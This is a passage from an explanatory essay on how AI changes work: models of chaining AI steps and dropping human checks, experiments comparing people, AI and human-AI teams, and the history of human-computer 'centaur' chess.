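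The switch does make the next improvement more valuable. Another percentage point of reliability saves about 4 minutes per job just before the firm moves to one chain and about 8 just afterwards, because the improvement then compounds over all five steps. The paper connects this pattern to the "productivity J-curve", in which the productivity gains from a new technology arrive late.

A continuous fall in cost may still be too steep to count as smooth. The paper also models a two-step job in which one step is much harder for AI than the other. As a score for AI quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.92, human time falls from 14 to 10.3 units while a person does the hard step. The firm then chains the two steps, and human time falls from 10.3 to 4 as the score rises to 1. If the score rose by 0.01 a year, the first year after the firm chained the steps would save as much human time as about 27 years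 at the rate just before. That is a large jump by AI Impacts' measure, even though the cost curve has no break. The missing-piece argument is therefore strongest in this model for jobs with one especially hard step.

The argument is stronger still if the missing skill arrives all at once. Suppose AI succeeds 90 percent of the time at four of the five steps but can't do the third at all. The firm runs two short AI chains with an hour of manual work between them, for a total of 2.2 hours of human time. If a new model then does the third step as well as the others, human time drops to 0.85 hours. Gap-filling had already saved more than half of the original five hours, but the new model still raises the speed-up from 2.2 times to 5.9 times.

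Task redesign could bring that gain forward. If the firm could leave out the third step, as the publisher did with footnotes, the other four would form one chain and need 0.76 hours. This would save about an hour and a half, more than the hour the step took, because it would also remove a check. The paper does not consider this kind of redesign, since its list of steps is fixed.

Chains also make the handover less abrupt. If AI succeeded at each task in the 100-task job 99.9 percent of the time, the firm could run the whole job as one chain with a single 12-minute check and finish about 75 times as fast as by hand. Dropping that last check could then raise the speedup from 75 to at most 100, compared with the jump from 4.8 to 100 when the firm dropped 100 separate checks. This result depends heavily on the assumption that one short check can cover 100 tasks.

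### When reorganizing does cause a jump

As the AI improves, the human time a job takes changes without jumps only if the firm can switch workflows freely and does so at the right moment. Suppose a regulator requires a check after each of the five steps. At a success rate of 90 percent, the job takes 2.8 hours of human time. If the regulator drops the rule, the job takes 0.85 hours, a fall of almost 70 percent with no change in the AI.

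A firm that is slow to reorganize can get the same result without any rule. If it set up three chains when AI succeeded 60 percent of the time and did not review them until the rate was 90 percent, one reorganization would cut its human time from 1.8 hours to 0.85. The longer a firm waits, the larger the eventual jump in savings, because it has been missing savings that better-run firms already have.

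Switching costs, by contrast, make measured productivity jump. Suppose that moving from two chains to one requires software and training that cost the equivalent of 0.3 hours per job. The firm then waits to switch until the success rate is about 82 percent, when switching cuts human time from 1.65 hours per job to 1.35, or by 18 percent. At that success rate, the expected savings just cover the cost of the change, so the firm comes out ahead only as AI improves further.

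Measured hours and output would jump in all three cases, but the firm's net gain does not jump when it has to pay for the switch.

### Redrawing the boundaries of jobs

The analysis so far has held each worker's job fixed, which *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* treats as the short run. In the long run, firms also decide which tasks belong to which job. In the model, a job costs the total skill it requires multiplied by the total time it takes, so a professor who wipes the board is paid a professor's rate for doing it. Narrower jobs avoid this waste, but splitting work into more jobs adds hand-offs, in which one worker has to explain to the next what has been done. A hand-off can cost more than it saves, as it would if a cleaner were called in halfway through a lecture to wipe the board.

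The paper works through a case with three tasks in which the first requires the most skill and is slow to hand over. Giving each task to a different worker costs 18.5, while combining the first two in one job costs 18, so the firm combines them. Suppose AI then takes over most of the first task, and checking its work requires less skill than doing the task. As the skill required falls from 3 units to 2, with all times unchanged, the cost of both arrangements falls to 14.5. Below 2 units, separate jobs are cheaper, so the firm splits the combined job in two. Again, the firm's cost does not jump when it switches, because both arrangements cost the same at that point.

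With different parameter values, AI could instead lead firms to combine jobs. AI makes a broad job cheaper by reducing the skill the worker needs, and it makes narrow jobs cheaper by reducing the cost of hand-offs. The paper therefore makes no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

In the chain model, an arrangement can change only by whole steps. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models a labor market in which the boundary between jobs can also move gradually. Gans orders tasks by the expertise they require and assumes that a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Adding easier tasks to a job means paying the expert wage for them, while giving them to someone else forces that person to reconstruct the earlier work. As technology improves smoothly, the content of jobs shifts gradually, as long as the number of distinct jobs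 stays the same.

Moving a boundary in this way saves very little, because the cost curve is almost flat near the best position. A firm that lags slightly behind therefore loses almost nothing. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, a boundary 1 percent out of place costs a hundredth as much as one 10 percent out of place. Job descriptions can therefore change a lot before an observer can infer much from the change about the value of AI.

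Gans finds that work reorganizes abruptly in two situations. One is when the number of jobs changes, for example because a role between two others disappears. The other is when a machine with standardized interfaces arrives, which can take over a task in the middle of a job without relying on what the worker knows about the rest of it. If operating the machine requires that knowledge, the worker's job may become wider instead. AI that only makes it easier to pick up someone else's work can also change how tasks are divided into jobs, without automating any of them.

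Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, distinguish jobs by how easily their tasks can be separated. If the tasks separate easily, AI takes over some of them and the person's job narrows. Otherwise, AI improves the person's performance without replacing them. Tightly bundled jobs should therefore gain from AI early, but they are also the jobs in which a worker's pace can limit output for longest.

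### Many firms at once

Firms will not all reorganize at the same time. Even if they all used the same model with the same success rate, when they reorganized a job would depend on its length. On the assumptions of the five-step example, a three-step job becomes a single chain at a success rate of about 62 percent, a four-step job at 71 percent and a ten-step job at 87 percent. Firms also differ in how well AI works with their records and software, and in when their contracts and budgets allow a change.

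These differences can turn many jumps into a gradual rise. Suppose 100 similar firms each face the 18 percent drop in human time that switching costs produced. If ten firms switch every quarter, their total human time falls by a little under 2 percent a quarter. If they all switch together, it falls by 18 percent at once.

A large improvement in a widely used model could lead many firms to redesign their work at about the same time. If one release raised the success rate from 60 to 90 percent, a single chain would become the best arrangement for jobs of three, four, five and ten steps. Human time in the five-step job could fall from 3.6 hours to 0.85. Firms would still take different amounts of time to install and trust the new model, but they would all have a reason to start at the same time. Frequent small releases would spread the changes out.

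*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* proves that, under strict assumptions, the combined output of firms follows a standard formula in which the inputs are checking work, manual work and capital, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. Firms have the same AI but differ in how well they can use it, so AI becomes worthwhile for more of them as checking becomes cheaper. The economy's mix of inputs therefore shifts even though no firm changes its own. But the proof assumes that every firm organizes its work identically, so it cannot show that reorganizations on different dates average out to a gradual gain. The result also holds for any elasticity below one, so it does not narrow down the total gain from AI.

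### Evidence from records of AI use

The paper tests three predictions using two collections of work steps. The first is O\*NET, a US database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Human raters had judged which tasks a language model could speed up substantially, and Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, published in 2025, showed which tasks people used Claude for. O\*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the paper uses GPT-5-mini, a language model, to order them. The second collection covers 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, with steps that practitioners had recorded in sequence.

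The model predicts that steps done by AI will occur in runs. They do, but the runs are short, averaging 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than in 1,000 random rearrangements of the same steps. The data cannot show whether AI carried out neighboring steps without a check between them, so a run may just be two adjacent tasks that people used Claude for separately. AI agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so they probably complete more steps in a row without a check now.

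A step should also be more likely to go to AI when its neighbors do. In O\*NET, a step is about 11 percentage points more likely to be done by AI when AI does the step immediately before or after it. In comparisons of similar occupations or similar activities, the difference shrinks to between 4 and 6 points, and the effect of steps two places away disappears. This test relies entirely on GPT-5-mini's ordering of the steps, because the business processes had too few comparable steps to repeat the test.

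The last prediction is that AI will do less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered. The O\*NET data show no statistically significant effect. In the business-process data, where people recorded the order of the steps, a one-standard-deviation increase in scattering is associated with a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations in the share of steps done by AI. The researchers argue that the effect appears where the order is measured well. That is plausible, but the business-process data also have a weakness. Each step's AI-use label comes from the most similar O\*NET task, and only 4 percent of steps were labeled as done by AI.

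The researchers checked the generated orders by trying ten other prompts, which gave much the same results. Their method also recovered known sequences "to a substantial degree". The runs are therefore less likely to be an accident of one prompt. They could still arise without any saving on checks if similar tasks are next to each other and also suit AI. The paper describes its findings as associations, not causal effects.

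None of the three tests follows firms over time. They support the idea that neighboring steps affect where people use AI, but they do not show that firms reorganize at thresholds or that costs stay continuous when they do. The paper does not test its long-run predictions because firms have had too little time to redesign jobs.

Freelance work may show such changes sooner, because a client can choose a new mix of tasks for each posting. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) studied postings on Upwork. Compared with other postings, those that mentioned AI skills, AI tools or the correction of AI output included slightly more tasks and combined tasks that clients had less often requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher than those of other postings in the same category and month.

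Chin and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that, among work messages to ChatGPT that matched the typical tasks of some occupation, 43.5 percent involved an occupation other than the user's own. We would expect this if AI makes it easier to take on a neighboring task than to hand it to someone else. But many of the Upwork postings are for building AI products, which is new work rather than old work reorganized, and a larger budget may just mean a larger project.

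## Experiments on whether a person makes up for the machine's weak skills

A person can make up for an AI's weak skills only if they are better than the AI at some part of the job, notice when the AI has gone wrong, and can fix the problem in less time than the AI saved. The editor in the footnote example met all three conditions, and the economic models mostly assume that other workers can do the same. Experimenters can test this assumption by comparing people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together.

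### Person plus AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, an organization that cared only about the measured result would have done better to give the whole task to the stronger of the two.

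That average combines two opposite results. On tasks that people did better than the AI, the combination of person and AI beat both, by 0.46. On tasks that the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. So people gain from an AI's help while it is weaker than they are, which fits the reply to the missing-piece argument. Once the AI is stronger, a person who still makes the final decision tends to make the result worse.

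The result also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and the AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone. When they created something, such as a text or a picture, the pair scored 0.19 above the better of the two, but this gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work lets the two divide the task, with the person supplying the idea and the AI the routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the entire decision, and the person then picked an answer.

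To choose well between their own answer and an AI's, people need to know when the AI is wrong. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people and an AI tried to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds in photographs. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time on both tasks. On the birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. On the reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they overturned more of the AI's correct answers than of its wrong ones. If the people's and the AI's mistakes were independent, at least one of them would have been right about 95 percent of the birds and 88 percent of the reviews. People with the AI could have done much better on the reviews if they had known whose answer to use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a similar failure among radiologists,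 who gave an AI's predictions too little weight and did no better with them on average.

These averages leave out the kind of job the missing-piece argument is about, because an experiment qualified only if it reported how well the AI did alone. On the footnote job, the AI alone produces nothing publishable, so an editor's help would count as a very large gain. The negative average is therefore weak evidence about the early stage, when an AI can't finish the job at all, and better evidence about the stage just before the handover.

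Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since built *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the numbers and update the averages. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, all on generative AI, and the results had hardly changed. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) had given some reason to expect an improvement, noting that the original analysis found no overall shortfall among studies from 2022 and 2023. The shortfall is less certain than the gain over people alone, because only 54 of about 450 experiments tested the AI alone. The collection also includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of which probably tested AI that is now well out of date.

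The new collection does have more evidence on how to divide work between people and AI. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labor showed larger gains over people alone and better results relative to whichever was stronger alone, the person or the AI. People filling gaps in the AI's skills would produce this pattern, but the experiments also differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

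To divide work between a person and an AI, someone has to know which of them is better at each part. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI can judge this for itself. An AI and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and they won together when either figure reached the target. On each turn, the AI decided which of them should move. When the person's route was shorter, three strong models gave the person the first move in about 80 percent of games. Otherwise, they nearly always moved first themselves. A weaker model, which solved only 22 percent of mazes alone, was not selective in this way. All four human players were among the paper's authors, so the result is only a hint. But if capable AI can tell when it needs help, people won't have to check everything to find where they are useful.

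### Doctors with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) mainly tested whether experts can recognize a good AI answer. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with either the usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 of the physicians were fully qualified and 24 were in training, and each had an hour for up to six cases.

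Graders who did not know which doctors had used the AI gave a median score of 76 percent to those with GPT-4 and 74 percent to those without. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 percent. The doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI therefore had most of the right answers, but giving doctors access to it barely improved their scores.

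Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. It adds that the uncertainty in the result, from 4 points worse to 8 points better, rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Written cases also favor a language model, because someone has already gathered the relevant facts. In a clinic, only a person could gather them, by examining the patient and deciding what to ask.

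Doctors did benefit from GPT-4 in a related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. Because doctors may have lacked practice at prompting, *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to work through the diagnosis with the clinician.

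Doctors may get better results with AI and still add little to what the AI achieves alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled clinical studies and found that doctors with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. The three studies that measured time found no overall saving. Documentation improved, but factual errors remained common, at about 26 to 36 percent. On this evidence, changes in training and procedure have not reliably made doctors with AI better at diagnosis than AI alone.

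### Translators with weaker and stronger models

Most of these experiments compare people who have an AI with people who don't. To learn whether the value of AI-assisted work rises smoothly as the AI improves, an experimenter has to give similar workers AI of different strengths. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has done this twice, and his experiments are the most direct test so far.

For the first experiment, Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text unaided, to measure their skill. For the next five texts, most had help from one of 13 language models, while a small control group had none. Three experienced translators graded every text on a seven-point scale, and an average grade of six or more earned a bonus.

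Access to any of the models cut the average time from 601 seconds to 414, with no loss of quality. Stronger models helped more. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators took 12.3 percent less time, their grades rose by 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations), and they earned 16.1 percent more per minute. Translators who had been slow on the unaided text cut their time by 21 percent per tenfold increase, and the fast ones by 5 percent. In this experiment, the AI made up for the translators' weak skills rather than the reverse, and the less skilled translators had more gaps for it to fill.

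This supports the claim that value builds up while people are still doing part of the work. Merali estimates that a model trained with about 10^23 arithmetic operations would provide 55 percent of the gain from the best model in the experiment, and one trained with 10^24 would provide 73 percent. The gains were not especially slow either. Training compute was growing about sixfold a year in this period, so a gain of 12.3 percent for each tenfold increase in compute works out at nearly 10 percent a year.

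### Consultants, analysts and managers

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models and a control group. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a report, analyzing an experiment and making slides. Workers received $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals graded it at least five out of seven.

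Better models had a less certain effect on speed this time. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6 percent less time, but the data are compatible with anything from 16 percent less to 6 percent more. Merali's main estimate, an 8 percent reduction in time for each year of model progress, is statistically firmer. However, it includes the workers without AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022. Part of the trend is therefore the difference between having an AI and not having one, which can't show whether the value of assisted work rises with the model's capability.

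The overall gain from AI is also smaller than it first appears. Merali reports that base pay per minute rose by 81 percent with AI, but the average task time fell only from 27 minutes to 25. Pay per minute can rise much more than average time falls if some workers finish very quickly. The gain in quality is clearer, at 0.6 points on the seven-point scale.

Some tasks in the experiment required software that the AI could not operate, such as a spreadsheet for a project timetable, because the models could only read and write text in a chat window. AI raised total pay by $1.58 a minute on tasks that consisted of analysis and writing, but by $0.34 a minute on tasks that required other software, an increase that could be due to chance. The gain was much smaller even though workers could operate the software themselves, which gives some support to the missing-piece argument. However, current agents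 can use such tools, so the same tasks might now give a different result.

#### Better AI, same grades

For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also graded answers the AI produced alone. Their scores rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than six out of seven. Surprisingly, the scores of people using the models stayed at about 4.3, however strong the model was. People improved on the weakest models' answers, which were no better than their own unaided work, but those using the strongest models turned in worse answers than the AI produced alone.

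| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Business tasks, weakest models | 3.5 of 7 | 3.3 to 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Business tasks, strongest models | 3.5 of 7 | 5 to 6 | 4.3 |

Merali concludes that people can improve only on work slightly better than their own, and that they pull much better work back toward their own level. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models another possible reason, that people misjudge an AI's capability and adjust their effort accordingly. Participants rated their use of the AI at 3.6 out of 5 on average, so some may also have used it for only part of the task.

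The consultants' flat line is uncertain. It comes from 167 pieces of work, which would also fit a rise of up to about 0.27 points per tenfold increase. The translators' grades rose by 0.25, so the two experiments' results may be consistent. But the consultants' data do not fit a rise of 0.51, the rate at which the AI alone improved. We can therefore be fairly confident that assisted quality rose more slowly than the AI's own, but less confident that it did not rise at all.

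### Whether the curve has a step

Merali's two experiments found no sudden jump in the value of assisted work, but they didn't test for one. Both papers fit straight lines to their data, which spread any sudden gain evenly over the whole range of models.

A moderate step would probably not have shown up in the data anyway. The translation experiment had about 107 texts per model, and the time per text varied enormously. Each model's average time is therefore uncertain by about 100 seconds either way, while a tenfold increase in training compute saved only 51 seconds. With that much noise, a few large steps would look much like a smooth slope. The consultants' experiment had only about 24 pieces of work per model. Grades in the translation experiment are less noisy than times, so a jump of a whole point between similar models would have been easier to detect. The models also covered only a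 little over two tenfold increases in training compute, so a step could lie outside that range.

A smaller experiment suggests that the gains from larger models can level off. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions with help from AI models that could look up documents. The models had 3 billion, 8 billion or 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). At every size, people using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone. Their accuracy improved when they used the 8-billion model instead of the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model made no clear further difference.

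This result and the consultants' grades resemble the low-elasticity case in the economic models, in which most of the gain comes early and more AI then adds little because human work is the limit. The early gains support the reply, but a plateau also leaves a stronger AI's additional ability unused until the person stops taking part in the work.

### Agents alone and agents with help

Most of the AI in these experiments answered questions, while newer agents carry out whole jobs. In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired 93 freelancers, who averaged almost ten years of experience, with agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The freelancers completed 386 sessions on 165 tasks from their own fields, including finance, law and medicine. The team then ran agents on the same tasks with no human help, using instructions an AI researcher had written, and had other AI agents grade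 all the results.

Whether a person improved the result seemed to depend heavily on the person. The quarter of workers with the highest estimated skill at working with agents beat an agent working alone 74 percent of the time, while the lowest quarter did so only 27 percent of the time. But Shao and colleagues estimated each worker's skill from these same sessions, about four per worker. Even if all workers were equally skilled, sorting them this way could give the top quarter a win rate of roughly 60 to 70 percent by luck.

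Better evidence suggests that some of the difference is real. Workers who reported more familiarity with language models before the study tended to score higher, though the relationship was modest. Habits that experts associate with skilled use of AI made a clear difference, but the number of messages a worker sent did not. An experienced professional can therefore know enough to fill a gap in the agent's skills and still not know how to work with the agent.

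Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work at the freelance marketplace Upwork, tested a narrower kind of help in *UpBench*. They gave three agents 322 real jobs from the site. Experts wrote a list of requirements for each job, graded the agent's first attempt and explained what was wrong. The agent could then try again. A competent person was therefore sure to notice the errors, but could only describe them, not fix them.

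| Agent's model | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 20% | 34% |

Feedback raised every agent's pass rate by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the stronger agent stayed ahead but still benefited from the expert. Of the failed jobs that went back with feedback, only 18 to 23 percent passed on the second attempt. Some of those might have passed on a second attempt without feedback, which Yi and colleagues did not test. If an expert had done the missing part by hand, more of the failed jobs would probably have passed, but at a higher cost.

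In Yi and colleagues' formula, a person's help is worthwhile when the value of the job exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success. If reviewing an agent's work costs $10 per job and raises the chance of success by 11.5 percentage points, it is worthwhile only on jobs worth more than about $87. As agents succeed more often by themselves, there are fewer failures for feedback to correct, so the threshold rises unless reviewing becomes cheaper.

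All of these agents are now well behind the best available. The jobs were also easy, because Upwork excluded complex projects. It says jobs this simple make up less than 6 percent of the value of services on its marketplace. On harder jobs, an agent would leave more gaps, but a person would also need longer to find and fix them.

### After the first afternoon

In nearly all these experiments, people used an unfamiliar AI, followed the researchers' procedure and finished within hours. Over several months, a worker could learn which mistakes a model often makes, and a firm could stop giving it the jobs it does badly. The doctors had little chance to do either in an hour with GPT-4. Practice could also make people worse at making up for an AI's weaknesses, if relying on it erodes the skill they need to catch its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues say their averages do not settle how working with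 AI affects learning, skill retention or the performance of whole organizations.

The experiments also put a person on every assisted task, including those that the AI would have done better alone, but a firm can choose whether to involve a person. On Merali's analysis and writing tasks, a firm that let the AI work alone as soon as its grades reached 4.3 would see quality rise without a jump as the models improved. If it instead kept its workers involved until the AI could score 6, quality would jump by 1.7 points, as much as the AI alone gained from more than three tenfold increases in training compute.

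Even a firm that switched at the right moment would see a jump in the amount of work it could do. The professionals were still spending about 25 minutes on each task, only two minutes less than people without AI, when the best models could already produce better analysis and writing alone. Removing the worker would save most of those 25 minutes at once, though someone would still need time to set the task and decide whether to trust the answer. The translators' time was falling faster, by 51 seconds for each tenfold increase in compute, but it would take about eight more such increases to bring it from 414 seconds to near zero. If AI learns to translate acceptably alone before then, the human time will end abruptly rather than gradually.

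Extrapolating in a straight line from short experiments is unreliable that far ahead, and firms could reduce human time sooner by checking only a sample of the work. Better AI shortened the translators' part of the work, but the consultants, analysts and managers spent nearly as long on each task as people without AI, even where their contribution had turned negative. Chess offers a longer record of how the human contribution changes, because people and programs kept playing as teams while the programs became far stronger than any person.

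## Human-computer chess from 1998 to 2026

Chess programs could play a whole game by themselves long before they could beat the best players, so a program alone can be compared with a centaur, which is a person and a program playing as one side. Elo ratings measure the difference in strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 200 points above should score about 76 percent.

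Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000, beat 32 chess computers at the same time in 1985 and lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. In a 2010 essay in the *New York Review of Books*, he wrote that contests between people and machines were interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because the machines were too weak before then and too strong afterwards. Centaurs, which are teams of humans and computers, went on beating programs for some years after 2004.

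### León, 1998

Kasparov thought people and programs could play as partners, and he tried it in 1998 in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria. Each player had a computer with a chess program and a database of a few million games. They used the program to check for tactical blunders, so they could concentrate on planning. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match in León ended in a 3–3 draw.

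Kasparov concluded that the machine had canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Similarly, AI helped the slower translators more in Merali's translation experiment. But the match in León had only six games, and Kasparov says the players had little time to consult their programs. No program played alone, so the match could not show whether a player with a program was stronger than the program by itself.

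### The freestyle tournaments of 2005–2008

Eight online tournaments later tested this on a larger scale. They are known as the PAL/CSS tournaments after their sponsors, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele*. Entrants could use any programs, computers, books or human helpers, and at first could also let a program play by itself. In most events, each side had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move.

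Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament in June 2005. Both were ordinary club players, with US ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they won the final 2.5–1.5 against a Russian grandmaster and a strong colleague, who also had computers. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, had failed to reach the quarter-finals.

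Kasparov thought the result showed the importance of process. He said that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, strong players who had machines but a worse process.

One tournament is weak evidence for such a general lesson, and two years later the amateurs' team came 54th out of 112 in the main stage of the sixth event. *Freestyle* (Nickel, 2008), written by a correspondence chess grandmaster who also competed, gives better evidence. It lists what the first seven champions had in common, which was strong hardware, good opening preparation and advanced knowledge of chess programs. Only three of the winning entries included an international master or grandmaster. Skill with the programs therefore seems to have mattered more than skill at chess, although the list does not show how many losing entrants had the same advantages.

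Programs playing alone were already close behind. One of them won the main stage of the second event in March 2006, with 7.5 points out of 8. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that by June 2007 about half the entrants were letting their programs play automatically. Five of the ten finalists had qualified this way. Mission Control, which won the main stage, was the program Rybka running on 32 processors.

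Centaurs did better in the final, three weeks later. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reports that a team led by Rybka's author won with 6 points out of 9, while Mission Control came sixth with 4. The runner-up had used automatic play for the first six rounds of the main stage, then started choosing the moves himself with a program's help. The fourth-placed entrant, however, took part in only two of his nine games and left the rest to his program.

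The results of the two stages probably differed because finalists knew their opponents in advance and could prepare. In the main stage, Nickel played Mission Control without knowing whether a person was involved. From the seventh event onward, entrants had to enter every move by hand, because automatic play had caused too many crashes and lost connections. The last two tournaments are therefore weaker evidence of how an unattended program would have done.

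### What the person contributed

The person's first contribution was to choose openings. In the deciding game of the 2005 final, Cramton and Stephen used an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of online games. At move 16, in a position that opening books listed as fine for their opponents, they played a strong move he had found in a correspondence game. By then they had more time on the clock than at the start, because each move added 15 seconds.

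People also chose between programs. In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton (2005) explain that they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because their programs agreed on them. Each then analyzed different continuations, and they compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each program tended to evaluate certain types of position, so they had some idea of which evaluation to trust when the two disagreed.

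Finally, people directed the search. A program chooses its move by looking only a limited number of moves ahead. A person can play out a promising line on the board and have the program analyze the position at the end, which extends the search along that line. In the first round of the 2007 final, a centaur beat Mission Control with an attack that depended on a sacrifice six moves later. Mission Control detected the sacrifice two or three moves too late and resigned.

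The freestyle players filled gaps left by their programs, even though they were much weaker than the programs at chess as a whole. In the experiments on human-AI teams, the team usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the human. The freestyle players avoided this because they were better than the programs at certain parts of the job and knew which ones.

The gaps were already getting smaller in November 2007, when Viswanathan Anand, then world champion, played two computer-assisted games against his predecessor, Vladimir Kramnik. According to Nickel, Anand said it was quite difficult in rapid chess to improve on the computer's moves.

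### Regan's comparison of teams and programs

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, a 2013 chess program, to analyze 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by programs alone from the same years. Each performance covered at least 100 moves by one entrant. Half of the program-only performances came from international computer tournaments and half from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests chess programs.

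Regan used three measures of quality:

- how often a player chose the same move as Stockfish
- how much worse the player's moves were than Stockfish's, on average
- the same average error, adjusted because players make larger errors when one side is well ahead

The teams did far better on agreement, taking 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They did slightly worse than the programs on the two error measures. Regan attributes this to the CEGT matches, which had lower errors than the other computer events. Programs in those matches had two hours for their first 40 moves, much longer than the freestyle teams had, so the comparison was not entirely fair to the teams.

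The teams' lead on agreement, however, probably overstates how well they played, because part of it reflects the kind of game they played. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that people steered games toward forcing positions, in which one move is clearly best and any strong player is likely to find it. The researchers estimated that a player rated 3050 would agree with the analyzing program 65 percent of the time in positions from three freestyle finals, but 59.5 percent of the time in positions from games between programs.

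The same paper rated the players on the quality of their moves, after allowing for how forcing the positions were. Games between programs tended to be much longer, so it also gave ratings that excluded moves after the 60th.

| Players | Rating on all moves | Rating up to move 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Teams, 2007–08 finals | 3106 | 3112 |
| Programs alone, November 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

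When all moves were counted, the teams led the programs of their own time by 121 rating points, enough to score about 67 percent against them. When only moves up to move 60 were counted, they led by 56 points, enough to score about 58 percent, and the statistical evidence for this lead was weaker.

Some of that lead may not have come from people. The analyzing program was a version of Rybka, and many teams had used earlier versions of it, so the analysis could have favored them. Many teams also had computers with four or more processors, while each program in the CEGT matches used one but had roughly twice as much time. In *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), Regan says that experts in the mid-2000s expected about 50 rating points from each doubling of speed, and that doubling the number of processors gives only 60 to 65 percent as much. At those rates, four processors would have been worth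 about 60 points to a team and the extra time about 50 points to a program, so the two advantages would nearly have canceled out. People probably did add something in 2007 and 2008, though perhaps less than 121 points.

By November 2013 programs alone played almost as well as the earlier teams of people and programs, so adding people had been worth about six years of progress in the programs. Regan and colleagues conclude that the teams' advantage "does not survive to today", but the ratings do not show this, because they compare new programs with old teams, and a team in 2013 would have had the new programs too. Better evidence comes from a freestyle event that the website InfinityChess held in early 2014. In a preliminary analysis, they found that people still made the games more forcing, but that teams no longer seemed to play better than programs alone.

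### Correspondence chess

The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use programs. Players can spend days on a move, so they have time to do much more than in a one-hour game. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, from around 2018, still described research into openings as joint work by a person and a program.

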